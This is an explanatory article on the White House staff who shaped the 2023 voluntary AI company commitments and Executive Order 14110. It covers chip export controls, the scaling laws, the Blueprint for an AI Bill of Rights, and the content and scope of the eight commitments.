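# White House staff in the 2023 voluntary AI commitments and Executive Order 14110

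## What did the White House do about AI in 2023, and which officials worked on it?

President Joe Biden's administration took two main steps on AI safety in 2023. In July it obtained voluntary commitments from the companies that build the most capable AI models. In October Biden signed an executive order that required the developers of the largest models to report to the government. Officials in the Executive Office of the President, which serves the president directly, produced both with several federal departments.

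On 21 July 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust, including testing models before release and marking AI-generated audio and video. In that day's fact sheet, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House also disclosed that it was already preparing an executive order. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in summer 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

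Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published it two days later as the 36-page *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Besides the safety of large models, the order covers workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, federal hiring and the government's own use of AI. Most of its provisions give a named official a task and a deadline. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

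### Timeline, January 2021 to January 2025

- 1 January 2021: the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act becomes law in the last weeks of Trump's first term, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.
- 20 January 2021: Biden takes office.
- 4 February 2021: Biden issues the memorandum that sets up his national security committees, which Bellinger (2021), in *National Security Memorandum 2*, compares with those of earlier presidents.
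- January 2023: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, releases a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The date follows from EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice by a privacy advocacy group.
- 16 February 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which also directs agencies to root out bias in AI.
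- 4 May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials meet the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden drops by. The White House (2023) published a list of those present.
- June 2023: Biden meets AI researchers in San Francisco.
- 21 July 2023: seven companies make the voluntary commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability sign up too. The month-by-month record of that summer comes from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
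- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 26 July 2024: Apple joins the commitments, and agencies report that they have finished the order's 270-day tasks on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
- 14 January 2025: Biden signs a further order, number 14141, on AI infrastructure.
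- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.

Most of the 2023 and 2024 entries are based on documents that the White House issued to publicise its own work. These are good evidence of when events happened and who attended, but they contain almost no information about which official proposed a measure or wrote its text.

### What an executive order can do, and how a draft normally reaches the president

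Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that such an order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore use one to direct departments, set deadlines, create councils and put existing statutes to new use, but not to appropriate money or create new powers. Courts can review what the order does, and a later president can revoke it.

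Those limits are visible in Executive Order 14110. It made every task subject to available funds. Its definition of "agency" left out independent regulatory agencies, so in several places it could only encourage them to act. The safety provisions that applied to private companies relied on older statutes. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 for reports from AI developers and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on cloud-computing firms with foreign customers.

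Revoking Biden's order did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under it, so a further Trump order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's.

Draft executive orders usually follow a process that dates from an order President John F. Kennedy issued in 1962. An official writes a first version, either because the president asked for it or because an agency wants a policy that it cannot impose on other agencies. The draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which circulates it to interested agencies for comments on policy, law and wording. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comment are common. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then checks form and legality. Next, the staff secretary, who controls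 the documents that reach the president, makes sure that the relevant White House offices agree. The president receives the text with the legal certification and a memo on any remaining disagreements, and decides whether to sign.

A White House faces no penalty for skipping a step in the procedure, and presidents have issued important orders without following it. So the procedure's existence doesn't prove that a particular order went through it. Richards, relying on a legal scholar's interviews with former officials, adds that presidents seldom take part directly in the drafting. A signature shows that the president accepted the text and took responsibility for it, but it is poor evidence of who came up with the contents.

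Whoever "holds the pen", the Washington phrase for keeping the master draft, has much of the influence over a document's wording. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in Trump's White House in 2025, described the job in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Agencies send in conflicting comments, and the person with the pen decides which to include. Ball was talking about Trump's AI plan, which was a report, not an order, but the same process would apply to any document that many agencies must clear.

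The July commitments were voluntary and did not go through the rulemaking process. An agency issues a rule under a statute, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comment, and the government can enforce it. The commitments had no penalty of their own. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. They could still have legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that deceives the public about its own conduct.

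### The offices and their powers

The chief of staff's office runs the president's agenda. It can decide which subjects get senior attention, how fast staff must work and which disputes go to the president, but it has no regulatory power. Executive Order 14110 gave the office the central role in carrying out the policy by making the deputy chief of staff for policy the chair of a new White House AI Council, with 28 other named members, including most of the cabinet. Because the order created the council, its membership is evidence of who supervised the work after October 2023, not of who drafted the order.

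The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is an advisory office. Congress created it in 1976 to provide the president with scientific and technological analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). Ball, who served there, said that it had no formal power, controlled no budget or important choke point in policymaking, and was traditionally the "little brother" of the National Security Council. He had a stake in the comparison because he was praising his own, smaller OSTP over Biden's, and he knew the Biden office only through former staff. But his point about formal power is consistent with the statute.

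According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), "NSC" can mean three things: the council of senior officials that Congress established in 1947, the staff who support it, or the whole process by which the White House settles security policy across departments. The NSC staff coordinate that process and prepare its meetings. Departmental deputies meet under the deputy national security adviser, and department heads meet under the national security adviser. A dispute can go from one committee to the next and finally to the president. The staff cannot order a department to issue a rule, but they help decide which question the department heads consider and how it is worded. Ball even claimed that in the Biden administration the National Security Council "runs the country", though he was again speaking at second hand.

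The National Economic Council does the same kind of coordination for economic policy, convening departments and advising the president. Its director sat on the AI Council. The vice president's office has only the authority over departments that the president delegates to it. Its influence in 2023 came from Harris's public role. She led the May meeting with the chief executives, and in July she convened consumer, labour and civil rights leaders on the risks of AI. Her chief of staff also sat on the AI Council.

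White House staff could shape the Commerce Department's assignment, but only the department had the legal power to demand reports from companies. The order directed the secretary of commerce to require those reports and to define which models and computing clusters the requirement covered, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. NIST, which is part of the department, also had to write guidelines for testing AI systems.

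### The main people

- Joe Biden, president, announced the commitments and signed the order.
- Kamala Harris, vice president, led the May 2023 meeting with the chief executives.
- Jeff Zients was White House chief of staff.
- Bruce Reed was deputy chief of staff and, under the order, chair of the AI Council.
- Jake Sullivan was national security adviser and head of the NSC staff.
- Arati Prabhakar was director of OSTP.
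- Gina Raimondo was secretary of commerce.
- Ben Buchanan was the White House special adviser on AI.
- Anne Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology.
- Tarun Chhabra led the NSC staff's work on technology and national security.
- Elizabeth Kelly was a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council.

The White House's account of the May meeting lists the first seven officials but not the last four, and the order assigns tasks to offices without naming anyone. The evidence for the last four's roles therefore comes from press reports and from what participants said afterwards, sometimes about their own work.

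Rank is a weak guide to which White House aides had influence. Aides hold one of three grades, which from lowest to highest are special assistant, deputy assistant and assistant to the president. Few reach the top grade. Ball arrived at OSTP expecting to need a promotion, but found that nobody cared about rank below the top grade. He also found that influence went to people others wanted in meetings because they knew the subject and could answer quickly.

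### Technical advisers and political leaders

Some of these officials were both experts and political appointees. Prabhakar ran the science office and was also an assistant to the president, the same grade as Zients, Reed and Sullivan. The president had appointed her, and she served his programme. Many lower-ranking advisers were also political appointees, though the White House had hired them for their expertise. Ball recalled that the personnel office questioned candidates about their loyalty to the president's agenda, and said that every administration does this.

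Type of appointment therefore cannot distinguish technical advisers from political leaders. Here, a technical adviser is an official whom the government brought in chiefly for knowledge of AI, computing or science, even if they were a political appointee. Political leaders are the president, the vice president, cabinet members and the senior aides who act for the president and answer for the whole programme. Prabhakar was a technical adviser by this definition, although her rank gave her a political leader's access. Buchanan is a clearer case because he was a scholar of AI and cybersecurity before he entered government. Reed and Zients were plainly political leaders.

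Some people fit neither description well. Kelly worked on economic policy and Chhabra on national security, and each had to master AI as part of a wider job. Some outside researchers are also hard to classify, because they entered government on loan from universities or non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and remained employees of those institutions.

### Training compute and FLOP

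Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model, comes up repeatedly in the history of the order. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have decimal points. Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed quantity of digits plus an exponent that places the point, much like scientific notation.

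For most models, the order's reporting requirement applied above 10^26 training operations. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would need about 400 million years to do that many.

FLOP here means a total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. The order counted the total operations that went into a model, and it separately covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

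## How did AI reach the top of the White House agenda between 2021 and spring 2023?

White House staff were working on AI well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two groups with different concerns did most of this early work. A handful of officials on the NSC staff believed that computing power would determine which country led in AI, and they wanted to keep the best chips out of China. At OSTP, a team under Alondra Nelson was concerned with automated systems that could already keep people from jobs and public benefits. Both groups published their main result in October 2022, but AI did not become a priority for the president until the following spring.

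### The NSC staff and the scaling laws

The core members of the NSC group were Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Buchanan gave the fullest account of its work in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He recorded it in late 2025, when events had gone much as he predicted, and disclosed that he advises Anthropic. Chhabra also spoke for Anthropic, which favours export controls, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Not all of the group came from outside government, since McGuire was a State Department civil servant, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

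Jason Matheny, another technology official, joined the administration in early 2021, at about the same time as Buchanan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Buchanan mentions him only as the colleague who asked whether the government could find ten more opportunities like the chip controls. That is weak evidence that Matheny was the group's early sponsor, and Buchanan credits others with the high-level backing.

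The group's main idea came from research on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a text, and they measure its error with a number called the loss. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the training compute. For compute, the relationship was roughly:

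L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11 per cent.

Each step improves the model modestly and costs ten times as much as the last. The finding mattered because the improvement was regular, so a developer could estimate how much better a far larger model would be before paying to train it. But a lower loss only means that the model predicts text better. The curve doesn't show which new abilities a larger model will have, or whether they will be dangerous.

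Buchanan called the paper probably the strongest technical signal of the period, because it gave mathematical support to an intuition that a few people already had. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, gave him further evidence that heavy spending on compute produced better models. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power in its AI competition with other countries.

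This idea had a direct implication for export policy. If more compute reliably improves AI models, a country that cannot get advanced chips will struggle to build the best models. The United States and a few allies dominated important parts of the chip supply chain, so Washington could restrict access. The scaling paper supports only the first part of this argument, since Amodei and his co-authors were studying language models, not trade with China. Buchanan said that in 2021 he could not prove his view to anyone.

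### How Sullivan came to back the chip controls

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was already receptive. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview he gave after leaving office, he said he had created a directorate for technology and national security on the NSC staff and had decided to follow the subject personally, along with industrial policy and China. He recalled staff banging on his door to stop crises from crowding out longer-term work such as chip controls.

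Buchanan gave a similar account, saying that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" and heard it out while most of the government was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Each man has an obvious reason to speak well of the other, but both describe staff bringing the proposal and Sullivan giving it time and protection.

According to Buchanan, the administration based its case for the controls on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the same chips. Officials who thought the scaling argument was speculative could support the policy on those grounds, so the group did not need to convince them that AI would transform the world.

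The proposal still had to go through the interagency process, which Buchanan found slow. He remembered someone in a meeting calling him "Professor Buchanan" and saying he had worked out the theory, but the people in the room were dealing with practice. He came to think some of the delay was fair, because the government was proposing to cut off the world's most populous country from an important technology. Large companies objected too, especially Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips.

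In September 2022, Sullivan gave a speech that committed the United States to keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Kevin Wolf, a former export-control official, told ChinaTalk that until then neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had explained what national security meant for technology trade with China beyond the traditional concerns of export control. At an event on 30 September, Chhabra said that the speech had four pillars and began with investment in American science and technology, so controls were only part of the programme (Brookings, 2022).

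The Commerce Department issued the controls a week later, on 7 October 2022. They restricted exports of advanced computing technology to China and barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting advanced chip development there without a licence. Companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately unless they obtained exemptions, according to the American Institute of Physics. The ban on help from Americans also covered factories making certain advanced memory chips, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The rule also covered American goods, software and technology that China could use to make its own chipmaking equipment. Lawfare expected the limits on computing power to weaken China's ability to train advanced AI models, as well as its work on weapons, supercomputers and surveillance.

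Buchanan had wanted the controls to go further. One option was to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, to chipmaking equipment. The administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead. Buchanan also regretted that controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, came only a couple of years later. He also said the 2022 rule should have used performance density, a measure of a chip's computing performance relative to its area, which the government adopted in 2023.

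Sullivan gave a different reason for restraint, saying that officials had considered the risk of Chinese retaliation in advance and kept the controls narrow to avoid escalation. He called this "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies. Buchanan accepted that someone in Sullivan's job had to balance concerns that a specialist did not. In this case the technical advisers supplied the idea and much of the design, while political leaders decided how far to take it.

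Few people outside government knew who had done the work. In December 2022 Eric Slesinger, an investor and former government employee, guessed that a small team with strong protection from above had driven the controls, probably from the White House. ChinaTalk reprinted his piece in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*. His guess fits Buchanan's later account but does not corroborate it, because Slesinger said he had no inside knowledge.

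The controls put no safety duties on American AI developers, but they left the White House with staff who understood the technology and treated compute as something the government could measure and regulate. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach with its 10^26 threshold. Buchanan later moved to a role with the chief of staff's office and worked on domestic AI policy.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

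Nelson, a scholar of science and technology, was acting director of OSTP. In October 2021 she and a colleague published an op-ed arguing that the country needed a bill of rights for AI. In an interview, *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work* (Stening, 2023), she said that the administration had arrived with an agenda for holding large technology companies to account. It was also worried about misinformation, the effect of social media on young people's mental health, and facial recognition, all of which involved AI.

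The resulting document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, came out in October 2022. It set out five principles for automated systems:

- They should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data.
- People should know when a system is making decisions about them and get an explanation of the result.
- People should be able to opt out and deal with a human being instead.

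It also called for the public to have a say in how developers build and deploy AI, according to *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023), the summary of a podcast interview with Nelson.

Discrimination was the clearest link between the Blueprint and existing law. Nelson's examples included systems that drop people from a pool of job candidates. She told Stening that employment, civil rights and privacy law already applied to new technology, and that the title did not mean Americans needed new rights. The document was supposed to explain what respecting those laws would require in principle and in engineering practice. She wanted a general audience, including high school students, to be able to read it. She also admitted that some of its demands, such as a human alternative, could be difficult and expensive to meet.

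The 73-page Blueprint had no legal force, though the administration could use it as a statement of policy. According to Time, Nelson hoped it would spur Congress to pass legislation.

About a year passed between the op-ed and publication. Nelson described almost a year of engagement with the public and interested groups, but she did not say how much of that time was spent on clearance by other offices and agencies. Clearance probably took much less than a year, since the consultation took place during the same period.

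Time credited Nelson with leading the White House response to the rapid changes in generative AI, which produces text and images. That description fits the 2023 debate better than the project she began in 2021. The Blueprint came out before ChatGPT, and the problems Nelson described to Stening came mostly from older systems that rank, recommend and identify. She said the evidence on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, was still unclear, and she was not persuaded by arguments that people would be unable to control it.

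Nelson left the White House in February 2023, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Former Top White House Technology Official Talks AI at UVA*. This was before the chief of staff's office took charge of AI. Officials continued to cite the Blueprint as a foundation for their work.

### ChatGPT reaches the Oval Office

The best account of the change that spring is *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report by Diamond based partly on interviews with Zients and Prabhakar. Diamond wrote that the surge of interest in ChatGPT moved AI from the margins of the White House to a central priority. From early spring, the chief of staff's office convened senior officials two or three times a week to discuss subjects ranging from cybersecurity to jobs and equity. AI also became a regular topic at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers.

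In early April, an aide demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden in the Oval Office, with Zients, Reed and Prabhakar present. Biden had recently presented Bruce Springsteen with the National Medal of Arts and joked that an old Supreme Court case over the Delaware River gave Delaware a claim to the singer, who comes from New Jersey. The aide asked the chatbot to summarise the case and turn it into a Springsteen song. Biden was impressed. The conversation also covered cybersecurity and employment.

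Prabhakar told the story slightly differently to Steven Levy of *Wired* in May 2024, in an interview that Quartz reported. In her version, Biden asked about the lawsuit, and the two of them had ChatGPT explain it to a first grader and draft a legal brief. The accounts agree on the subject and the president's reaction but differ on the prompts and who gave them, which is unsurprising a year after the event.

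The demonstration did not start the White House's work on AI, though it may have strengthened Biden's interest. Diamond reported that Biden ended the meeting by telling his aides that AI should be a top priority, but also that this had been clear in the West Wing for weeks.

On 4 April, Biden also held a meeting on AI. The White House said he would discuss rights, safety and the need for Congress to protect children and limit data collection. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) quoted Russell Wald of Stanford describing the American approach to commercial AI until then as largely "laissez-faire". According to a later Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), the president's science advisory council and the Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings before officials drafted the order. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

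Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, as interest in ChatGPT was soaring. Several people familiar with the work told Diamond that Zients was partly responsible for the faster pace, and a senior official called him an "accelerator". Zients had a background in the technology sector, and he argued that the government had to act within weeks or the technology would overtake its rules. The White House's *ICYMI* (2023), a collection of press coverage from 20 June, includes several reports that his office was running the effort. These reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they relied largely on what White House officials had told reporters.

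Reed's role is harder to document. According to Nancy Scola's November 2023 profile of him in *Politico Magazine*, Reed met in spring 2023 with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up in 2018 that criticises the harmful effects of technology. Biden and Zients then gave him the job of writing an AI strategy. Diamond's report mentions neither event, though it places Reed in the Oval Office for the demonstration. On 20 June Biden met Tristan Harris, the Center's executive director, with other researchers and advocates in San Francisco. That meeting confirms that the Center had access to the White House by the summer, but not that it changed Reed's mind or the president's.

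Reed's connection with the Center suggests that he was already worried about the technology industry before ChatGPT. Many of his colleagues were too. Diamond found officials preoccupied with Washington's failure to regulate social media early, and Biden made the same comparison with social media in San Francisco. The senior people who took up AI in 2023 therefore applied the lesson of social media to a technology that some of their own staff had been studying for years.

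By June, officials were listing existing regulations that could apply to AI and looking for gaps. They were also preparing executive orders and working with companies on safety commitments, after the chief executives' visit on 4 May.

### Would this have happened without ChatGPT?

Some of the government's AI work would probably have continued whatever OpenAI released. NIST published its risk framework in January 2023 after work that began before ChatGPT appeared, and the Office of Management and Budget already owed agencies guidance, which Diamond called long-awaited, on their own use of AI. The chip export controls were already in force. OSTP had argued against algorithmic discrimination, and Biden's racial equity order of February 2023 took up the same concern.

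The faster pace and the involvement of the president's closest aides were new. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond that, before the change, they had worried it was giving AI too little attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, an official panel of outside experts, said they would have answered the same questions very differently six months earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked at OSTP until the summer of 2022, said ChatGPT spread concern to the general public and sent Congress and the White House into "high gear". He had helped make policy in the quieter period, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the change.

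Buchanan's interview gives a little more evidence for the same view. He recalled that officials were "looking for things in 2023 to do on AI" when he pushed for a government contest in which AI systems would find and repair software flaws. Senior people wanted action, and staff with ideas could now get them adopted. He also said he was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest steps, meaning the chip controls, before the rest of the world noticed AI. Neither he nor Nelson described any plan from before ChatGPT to make developers report to the government on their largest models.

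Staff had prepared for competition with China and for discrimination by automated systems, but much less for safety rules on the most capable American models. Leaders supplied the urgency inside the government, but they were reacting to a commercial product, ChatGPT, and to public alarm about it. The usual account, that staff did the preparation and leaders supplied the urgency, is therefore only partly right. Zients may have made a difference of his own, but he arrived so soon after ChatGPT's release that nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

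A different product might have had the same effect later. The scaling laws gave good reason to expect stronger models, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor, in March 2023. But the administration took about seven months to get from its spring meetings to a signed order. If it had started a year later, the order would have come around the November 2024 election, leaving agencies less than three months to carry it out before Trump took office.

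## How were the July 2023 company commitments negotiated, and were they kept?

The White House and the companies settled the commitments in eleven weeks, between a meeting on 4 May 2023 and Biden's announcement on 21 July. Nearly all the public evidence about who wrote the text comes from one magazine profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. There is more evidence on whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. They found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised.

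### From the 4 May meeting to a draft

Four chief executives attended the May meeting: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent, Alphabet. The White House listed ten officials as attending, led by Harris. Arati Prabhakar of OSTP was the only one in a scientific post, and Gina Raimondo of Commerce was the only department head. The others were senior White House aides, including Reed, Zients, Sullivan, the president's domestic and economic policy chiefs and the White House counsel.

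The discussion covered three subjects, according to the White House:

- how open companies should be about their systems with policymakers and the public
- how to check that the systems are safe, secure and effective
- how to protect the systems from attackers

The White House summary, published on the day of the meeting, covered three subjects that reappeared in July as commitments on public reporting, testing and the security of model weights. These subjects were therefore under discussion before the companies had sent in any proposals. The summary doesn't show whether officials or executives raised them.

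Biden dropped by and told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The White House said only that the executives had agreed to keep talking to the administration. Nancy Scola reported in her *Politico Magazine* profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, that the administration told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what they might agree to.

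This approach fitted Reed's experience. He told Scola that while advising Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, he came to believe that advocates and government could force technology companies to write new rules for themselves. In 2018 he helped broker California's privacy law, partly by working out that Apple might be willing to negotiate. The law passed even though privacy advocates thought it far too weak and the industry thought it unworkable.

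Officials later defended the commitments to Scola as what was possible in a month, but the announcement came 78 days after the meeting. The month may have covered only the companies' first response or only the drafting. CNN reported in June that officials were already working with companies on safety commitments (see the previous section), so the drafting probably started well before July.

Scola doesn't report what each company proposed, how many drafts there were or what officials asked for and failed to get. Amazon, Inflection and Meta signed in July although their chief executives had not attended the May meeting, and neither Scola nor the White House explains who approached them. Scola's account is also biased toward giving Reed's office the leading part, because he was her subject, he gave her two interviews, and some of her other sources were his allies. The other press reports that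 describe the chief of staff's office as in charge have a similar weakness.

The published text does not identify who wrote it. The Press Herald's *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), a newspaper commentary, complained that the document had no letterhead, author, signature, reference number or date, and did not mention the White House. The last point is only narrowly true, because the introduction promises further action by "the Biden-Harris Administration". The list that follows states what the companies intend to do. This layout fits Scola's description of a joint product, but it does not show who wrote which parts.

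### What OSTP, the NSC staff and the Commerce Department contributed

Prabhakar attended the May meeting and, according to Scola, was a regular at the AI meetings that Reed chaired three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), an Associated Press interview published in Fortune, described her as one of the experts Biden turned to on AI and said she was helping to guide a policy that relied partly on cooperation from big technology companies. The interview shows her general role a month after the announcement, but not that she or her office wrote any of the commitments. OSTP's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights may have had some influence on them. At the May meeting the administration asked the companies to act consistently with it, and two of its main subjects, discrimination and privacy, appear in the July text.

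Sullivan also attended the May meeting and Reed's regular sessions. Several commitments deal with subjects his NSC staff worked on, including biological weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights. But the companies had their own safety researchers who worried about the same things, so the overlap is weak evidence of who proposed those commitments. Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the chip export controls, became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023, in the middle of the talks. He probably took part in them, but Scola does not mention it.

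The Commerce Department had the clearest influence on the commitments. The information-sharing commitment cites the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a Commerce agency, as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt. Raimondo attended the May meeting, sometimes joined Reed's sessions, and hosted the second group of signatories with Zients in September.

Some of the text required knowledge of how AI systems might fail, such as the idea that a model could make copies of itself. Reed is an unlikely source for that, since he told Scola that people could make technology policy without understanding "how these microscopic things work" and that a common-sense view was enough. The technical content therefore probably came from the companies, technical advisers in the White House, or both. The companies knew the most about their own models, and the text would also bind them.

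### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the first two commitments under safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust.

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The companies would use independent experts as well as their own staff. They would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the effects of connecting a model to tools or physical systems, self-copying and bias. According to Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a law firm's commentary, the companies already tested their models before release. The list of risks was more specific than a general promise to test, but the companies did not commit to any amount of testing or to any result that would stop a release.

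2. Work towards sharing information, with one another and with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The companies would also set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. This was mostly new. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month.

3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Only staff whose jobs required it would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. The companies already had good commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the formal insider programme was probably the larger demand.

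4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses. A company could offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already had. Many software firms already paid people who reported security flaws. Paying for reports of unsafe behaviour by a model went further.

5. Mark AI-generated audio and images. The companies would develop watermarks, which are signals hidden in a file, or provenance data, which records where the file came from. They would also build tools that let people check whether a company's own system had made something. This was the most concrete new promise, though it had wide exceptions. It did not cover text, the default voices of AI assistants or content that nobody would mistake for reality. It also applied only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed its watermarking method, and it set no date for that.

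6. Publish reports on the abilities and limits of each important new model, with the results of safety tests and a discussion of effects such as bias. Slaughter and May noted that some companies already published part of this information and held back the rest, citing competition or safety. The commitment left them room to continue, since they had to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only where disclosure was responsible.

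7. Give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including discrimination and threats to privacy. The companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research and protect children. They set no targets.

8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber attacks, and support education about the technology. Much of this matched what the companies already wanted to do commercially.

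The AI newsletter *The Batch* similarly wrote in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that the companies may already have been following most of the guidelines on the whole list. Its publisher, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, thought most of the points were vague. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* he called watermarking the test of whether a voluntary approach could work.

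### Which models the commitments covered

Under a clause above the list, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan.

Five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports, applied only to models more powerful than any already released. They therefore covered no model the public could use on the day of the announcement. GPT-4 was among the most capable systems in the world, yet OpenAI owed nothing under them for GPT-4 as it stood. A company could also release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without triggering them. The other three commitments, on sharing information, research and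 social benefit, did not depend on particular models and applied at once.

The clause did not explain how to measure whether one model was more powerful than another. It was also unclear whether the "current" frontier meant July 2023 or would move as companies released better models. If it moved, only a new leader would be covered, and the company in second place could release each new model without any of the five duties. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed three months later, set a numerical threshold of 10^26 training operations for the models companies had to report.

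The White House rewrote the clause when it added signatories in September. Wang and colleagues point out that the new version covered models more powerful than the most advanced one the company had already produced. A company well behind OpenAI would now take on duties whenever it released its own best model yet. Existing models and less powerful new ones were still not covered.

### The companies that joined later

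Raimondo and Zients announced the second group, of eight companies, in September 2023. Several were not direct rivals of the first seven. Nvidia, for example, designs chips, and Palantir mostly sells software for analysing data. Apple signed in July 2024, after introducing its Apple Intelligence features. By then the White House was calling the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

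The commitments suited the companies less well as more of them joined. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments, though some developed few models of their own and so had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues think the White House should have written separate commitments for each company or each kind of business. The administration did this in 2024, when it obtained voluntary commitments on sexual images that AI creates or alters. Meta and Microsoft had different duties under those commitments because they run different platforms.

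### The criticism that the commitments were toothless

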